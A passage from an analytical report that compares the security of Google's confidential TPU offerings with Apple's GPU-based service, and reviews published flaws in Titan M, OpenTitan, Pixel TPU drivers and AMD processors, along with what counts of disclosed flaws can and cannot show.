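| | Hardened TPU platform | TPU 8tx | Apple's service on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
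| Who it serves | Users of Google's Private AI Compute | Google's cloud customers, once it is available | Apple's users |
| Accelerator | Google's TPU | Google's TPU | Nvidia's GPU |
| Who must collude or fail | Several Google employees, or Google as a company | AMD's protection on the host, or perhaps Google alone on the TPU | At least two vendors for the most sensitive components, or Apple alone if it approves malicious software |
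| What outsiders can inspect | Program hashes, a public record and an audit by NCC Group | No code or evidence specific to 8tx so far | An open-source host stack, with compiled programs and access to live machines promised |
| Who holds final approval | Google | Probably the customer for its own software, and AMD and Google for their firmware | Apple |

Apple's design is the strongest of the three for someone who worries about Google itself, if Apple keeps its promises. Someone who worries about a rogue employee has less reason to prefer it, because Google already has detailed controls for that threat. 8tx might be nearly as good as Apple's design or only slightly better than the hardened TPU platform, depending on details that Google may yet publish.

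There is no evidence that Apple looked at TPUs and judged them unsafe. Apple's announcement doesn't mention TPUs or give a reason for using GPUs. In June, Google had no confidential TPU to offer customers, while Nvidia's GPUs had a protected mode that other companies were already using. Apple may also have considered price, supply or how easily its software would run. If Apple still chose GPUs after 8tx became available, that would be more revealing, though even then security might not be the reason.

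### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Google used to keep its large TPUs in its own data centres. Vahdat writes that customers can now install them in theirs, and that the TPU business has nearly 100 customers, though many presumably still rent. TechRadar reports that Oracle plans to offer TPUs on its cloud and that Google will let selected customers put TPU 8tx in their own buildings. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Anthropic is buying about 400,000 Ironwood chips outright.

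Buying a machine lets Anthropic control who can touch it, but not necessarily what code it accepts. There is no public information on who holds the firmware signing keys for these machines, who checks their attestations or who decides when they install an update. It isn't even clear whether they contain Titan chips. The terms of Anthropic's contract, which are not public, may settle all of this. Google's design for its own fleet gives some idea of what could happen.

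**Firmware signing.** Google probably still signs the TPU's firmware, since it designs the chip and doesn't publish the code. If the boards use the older Titan chip, it will accept only firmware that Google has signed. OpenTitan lets a chip's owner take control of it. But Google was still preparing OpenTitan for data centres in early 2026, so the Ironwood machines that Anthropic is buying may not have it.

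**Attestation.** In Google's fleet, Google supplies the machine's policy, the reference values and the verifier, and only Google's systems can use Titan's attestation features. Google could run the same service remotely for Anthropic's machines, but it would then know what hardware Anthropic had and which software versions it ran. Anthropic has already warned investors that its suppliers might learn about its business. Google could instead give Anthropic the verifier and the reference values. Anthropic could then check for itself that the firmware was what Google had approved, but it couldn't check what the firmware did.

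If Google can install firmware on Anthropic's machines remotely, it can also install a malicious version, or a government can order it to. Anthropic would be safer if it received each update as a file, kept a copy and chose when to install it. Google could still sign something harmful, but Anthropic would have the evidence. However, Anthropic might install an urgent fix later than Google would have. Anthropic would also depend on Google to keep supplying fixes, which gives a competitor some power over machines that Anthropic owns.

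The move also changes who the likely attackers are. In its own building, Anthropic has to protect the weights from its own technicians or those of the building's operator.

This is where a confidential TPU could help most. Lohmeyer has argued, in remarks that TechRadar takes from the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE, that 8tx reduces the risk from people with physical access even in someone else's data centre. Suppose an AI company puts its weights on 8tx machines in a building that another cloud company runs. With AMD's attestation, the AI company could get evidence about the host without relying on the cloud company's staff. It would probably still rely on Google for evidence about the TPU, and Google may never enter the building. The staff there could have months alone with the machines. Nvidia's threat model for its own confidential computing excludes physical attacks, and Google has not yet published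 one for 8tx that shows whether it excludes them too.

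## Flaws found by outsiders and what they show about closed and open parts

Anyone who buys a Pixel phone can spend months examining its Google-designed security chip in private. Researchers have done this, and their results are some of the best evidence on whether outsiders find flaws that Google missed.

### Titan M, the phone chip

Google began putting a chip called Titan M in its Pixel phones in 2018. The chip takes part in secure boot and protects the phone's most sensitive keys. In *2021: A Titan M Odyssey*, Melotti, Rossi Bellom and Teuwen (2021) noted that Google had never published the chip's source code, though it had said it intended to. But the compiled firmware was stored unencrypted in the phone's file system, so they could reverse-engineer it.

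They found several flaws, including that the chip accepted old firmware. It seemed to contain a defence against this, but nothing used it. They installed a version with a known bug and used it to run their own code on the chip, the first time anyone was known to have done so.

Melotti and colleagues found a more serious flaw the following year, CVE-2022-20233 (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws). *Attacking Titan M with Only One Byte* describes how they ran the firmware in an emulator and fed it large numbers of generated messages. One message made the chip write a single byte in the wrong place. They used this to build an attack that could read the chip's memory, including keys that apps had stored under its protection. An attacker first needed full control of the phone's operating system or physical access to the chip's wiring. Google rated the flaw critical and fixed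 it in June 2022. It paid a $10,000 reward, then raised it to $75,000 after the researchers showed that they could extract a key.

According to the researchers' published timeline, they reported the flaw on March 2. Two weeks later, Google's Android security team still couldn't see the error, even though it had a precise description of the bug, had run the researchers' demonstration, and had read the relevant source code. The team passed the report to the chip's engineers, and Google identified the flaw by late April, after waiting for the right hardware. This strongly supports outside inspection, though the people who missed the flaw hadn't written the firmware.

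It's harder to say what this means for servers. *Dissecting Google's Titan M Chip* (Patterson, 2022) describes Titan M as derived from the chip in Google's data centres, and both chips keep two copies of their firmware and prefer the newer one. But the 2022 bug was in code that handles keys for Android apps. A server has no obvious use for that code, so the data-centre Titan probably doesn't have the same bug.

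The unused defence against old firmware is more worrying. Google describes a similar defence for the data-centre Titan, with keys that depend on the firmware version, and it may well work as described. But people had to test a real Titan M chip to learn that its defence was inactive, and there is no public copy of the data-centre firmware to test.

### What people have found in OpenTitan

Researchers can study OpenTitan without first reverse-engineering it. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes how one group traced the flow of information through the controller for the chip's one-time-programmable memory, which holds permanent settings and secrets. The group found a weakness, located its cause and wrote a hardware patch, which the project accepted. If the chip had been closed, they might have reported a symptom, but they couldn't have written the patch.

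AI has now made this kind of search much cheaper. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the source code of several open roots of trust and a short description of what each project was trying to protect. Some agents looked for flaws, others tried to refute those findings, and another wrote tests to demonstrate the flaws that were left. On OpenTitan, the agents examined 23 firmware files and 100 hardware design files. Eight findings survived, three in the firmware and five in the hardware, and the project's maintainers confirmed all eight as new. The two scans cost $193.50 in total.

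MacDonald and colleagues are withholding details until the projects have fixed the flaws, so it isn't clear whether any of the five hardware flaws are in chips already on sale, where no update could repair them.

Four of the five authors did this work while at Google, which started OpenTitan, so it isn't a clear example of outsiders doing better than the owner. Google could also run the same agents on the closed Titan's firmware, and perhaps it has, but anyone with $200 can now repeat the search on OpenTitan, including people who want to attack it. *SYNFI* (2022) makes a similar point about attackers and concludes that the designers of an open chip have to check rigorously that its defences work.

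### The small TPU in Pixel phones

Pixel phones also contain a small TPU, the EdgeTPU, and the source code of its kernel driver is public. Google's *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2025) for December lists seven TPU flaws. Six, which Google rated high severity, could give an attacker greater privileges. Google's *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2026) for June lists three more, rated critical, high and moderate. Google fixed all ten in its regular updates.

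CertiK, which sells security services, found the critical flaw and the high-severity one from June. It warns in *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* that attackers might get past the barrier between Android and the TPU, then run unauthorised operations on the chip or read its data. CertiK has a commercial reason to make this sound important, but Google assigned the "critical" rating.

*PUB-A-494623587* (2026), an entry in the public flaw database OSV, describes the high-rated flaw as an integer overflow in the TPU's firmware. A number grew too large for the space reserved for it, which could make the firmware write to the wrong part of memory. The moderate flaw was in the public driver, which could use a piece of memory after giving it up, according to OSV's *PUB-A-467353904* (2026). An attacker needed high privileges on the phone to exploit either flaw. It is also hard for an ordinary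 app to reach the driver. Jenkins (2024) found that on the Pixel 7, an app may have to be on an approved list before a more privileged program will give it access.

These bugs probably don't exist in Cloud TPUs, which are very different chips and have used a different driver interface since v5. But Cloud TPUs also run firmware, which may also have to handle commands from a hostile program. Needing root access (full administrative rights) is a serious obstacle on a phone, but someone who rents a TPU already has it on their virtual machine, so a similar flaw in a Cloud TPU could be easier to reach.

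#### Public code that nobody had fixed

The Pixel 10 has a separate driver for its video chip, and the driver's source code is also public. Two researchers working with Google's own bug-hunting team audited it for two hours and found a flaw that let a program read and change the whole kernel. The team, Google Project Zero (2026), called the flaw "extremely shallow". Five months earlier, it had reported a bug with the same impact in another driver by the same developers, and had hoped the developers would check the rest of their work.

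Google patched the video driver 71 days after the report, which was fast for an Android driver. But the flaw had reached phones on sale even though anyone could have read the code. People may assume that someone else has already checked public code, or they may have no reason to examine a video driver.

### Apple's research environment

Apple tries to give outsiders a reason to look for flaws in its private AI service. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes rewards of up to $1 million for the worst flaws and a virtual research environment that runs the server software on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can download each release, run it, change it, debug it and read some of its source code.

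A researcher at Sentry, a security company, used this environment to find CVE-2026-20685, and Apple paid $150,000 for it. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the program that sets up a server as it starts unpacked downloaded files without checking where their names would place them. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could therefore write files with full privileges, and the researcher used this to send the server's telemetry to another machine. In the published source code, a function for validating part of the configuration was empty.

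Attestation would not have detected this flaw, because the vulnerable program was part of the software Apple had approved. The flaw was in the service that runs on Apple's own operating system. Apple's newer service on Google Cloud uses a different host stack and may never have had it.

An outsider seems unlikely to find a comparable flaw in Google's hardened TPU platform, because Google doesn't offer a copy that people can run themselves. Google pays for reports of flaws in its cloud products, but its *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* discourage automated tools that send large amounts of traffic, which is reasonable on a live service with other users. The Titan M researchers, by contrast, could send their emulator as many messages as they liked.

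### AMD's processors and TPU hosts

In November 2026, Google Cloud warned customers about three side-channel flaws in Turin, AMD's fifth generation of EPYC server processors. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) traces this kind of leak to the timing of certain instructions.

The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines, and between a virtual machine and its host. Within a single virtual machine, one program might still infer data belonging to another program or to the kernel. To remove this risk, customers have to install an operating system patch when one is available, then stop and restart the machine. Google rated the problem medium, and neither Google nor AMD reported any attacks. AMD had said that this generation was not vulnerable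 to two of the three flaws, but later corrected itself.

Google's warning covers five series of machines and doesn't mention confidential virtual machines or TPU hosts. But the TPU 8tx host and Google's confidential GPU machine both use this generation of processor, so they presumably need the same fixes. The practical risk on 8tx may be small if all the programs in a virtual machine belong to the same customer.

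Two other attacks published the same month are more serious for confidential machines. *SKYFALL* builds on the same class of flaw and lets someone who controls the host read data from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, which is supposed to keep out exactly that attacker. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the second attack, Mior, also allows forged attestation reports.

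If Mior works on the processor in 8tx, a rogue host could produce a report that appeared to come from AMD's hardware. This would undermine the main evidence a customer could get without relying on Google.

### The record for Cloud TPUs

Web searches for CVEs in Cloud TPU software or libtpu return only flaws in Pixel phones. The twelve notices in Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* from September 16 to October 28, 2026 don't mention TPUs. These searches could have missed something, but any public record of flaws in Cloud TPU software is at least hard to find.

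People have found flaws in the layers below. In 2026, Google fixed a serious bug in KVM, the open-source code its hypervisor uses, and Google Cloud says it patched its hosts while they were running. SecurityWeek reports that academics combined two weaknesses in Intel processors to leak data from Google Cloud's hypervisor and from another customer's virtual machine. So researchers examine Google's servers when they can rent one or read some of the code.

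### What a count of flaws can show

It is tempting to read the empty record as good news. But the number of published flaws depends on three things:

published flaws = flaws that exist × share that someone finds × share that the owner publishes

Suppose a closed component has 50 flaws, people find 20% of them, and the owner publishes 10% of those found. The public record then contains one flaw. Suppose an open component has 20 flaws, people find half, and the owner publishes 80% of those found, so the record contains eight. The open component looks eight times worse but has fewer than half as many flaws. These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence about how many flaws components have, what share people find, and what share owners publish.

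The best evidence on how many flaws are made public comes from Caliptra. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed about seven months of changes to its core firmware and counted 34 fixes for security-relevant bugs, only five of which had CVEs. Some of the other 29 were in unfinished features or added an extra layer of defence, so the maintainers weren't necessarily hiding anything. But outsiders could find those 29 only because Caliptra's change history is public. If TPU firmware, whose change history isn't public, had the same flaws and CVEs, the public would see at most five of them.

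Google doesn't always announce its fixes. GitHub Security Lab records that a flaw it had reported in the Pixel 6's graphics driver was "fixed silently" in March 2023. But seven of Google Cloud's twelve recent bulletins disclosed flaws in hosted services that Google had already fixed. One let a customer send commands inside Google's production network under a privileged identity. Google patched it in June and disclosed it 103 days later, though it could probably have kept quiet. These disclosures make it less likely that Google hides every flaw in its closed systems, but they don't show what share it publishes.

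A long list of flaws may also mean that many people have been looking. Google Cloud's bulletins on confidential virtual machines from February 2024 to April 2026 include six about AMD and one about Intel. AMD (2026) says its own staff and other companies found the server flaws it published in February during audits. A joint review of Intel's TDX by Google and Intel found dozens of vulnerabilities, bugs and possible improvements, according to SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise*. That review made Intel's record look worse but presumably made TDX safer.

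Caliptra maintainers who judged the same findings agreed only 51% of the time on whether a finding was a security bug. One cared more about whether an attacker could exploit it, and another about whether a required defence was missing.

For Cloud TPUs, a lack of people looking is probably a large part of the explanation. Researchers have no firmware file to study, and many bugs in libtpu would give an attacker nothing new, because the library runs inside the customer's own virtual machine. It would take other evidence to separate the possible explanations:

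| Why there are few public flaws | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The component has few flaws | Skilled people with full access searched for a long time and found little |
| Few people have looked | Few hours of outside review, few bounty reports, and many old flaws when someone finally does look |
| The owner repairs flaws silently | An internal list of fixes much longer than the public one, or security fixes that researchers discover by comparing two releases |

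Google could provide some of this without publishing its code. It could have two teams review the TPU firmware separately, then publish how many flaws each team found and how many both found. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10 and 6 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. If only one flaw is the same, the estimate rises to 120. Both teams would probably find the easiest flaws, so the true total may be higher. MacDonald and colleagues saw worryingly little overlap in Caliptra, where five scans with the same AI model reported 25 distinct issues and 16 of them appeared in only one scan.

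Google could also let customers check its repairs to TPU firmware, as it did when it fixed an AMD flaw that affected confidential virtual machines in 2025. It told customers which firmware version numbers to look for in their attestation reports.
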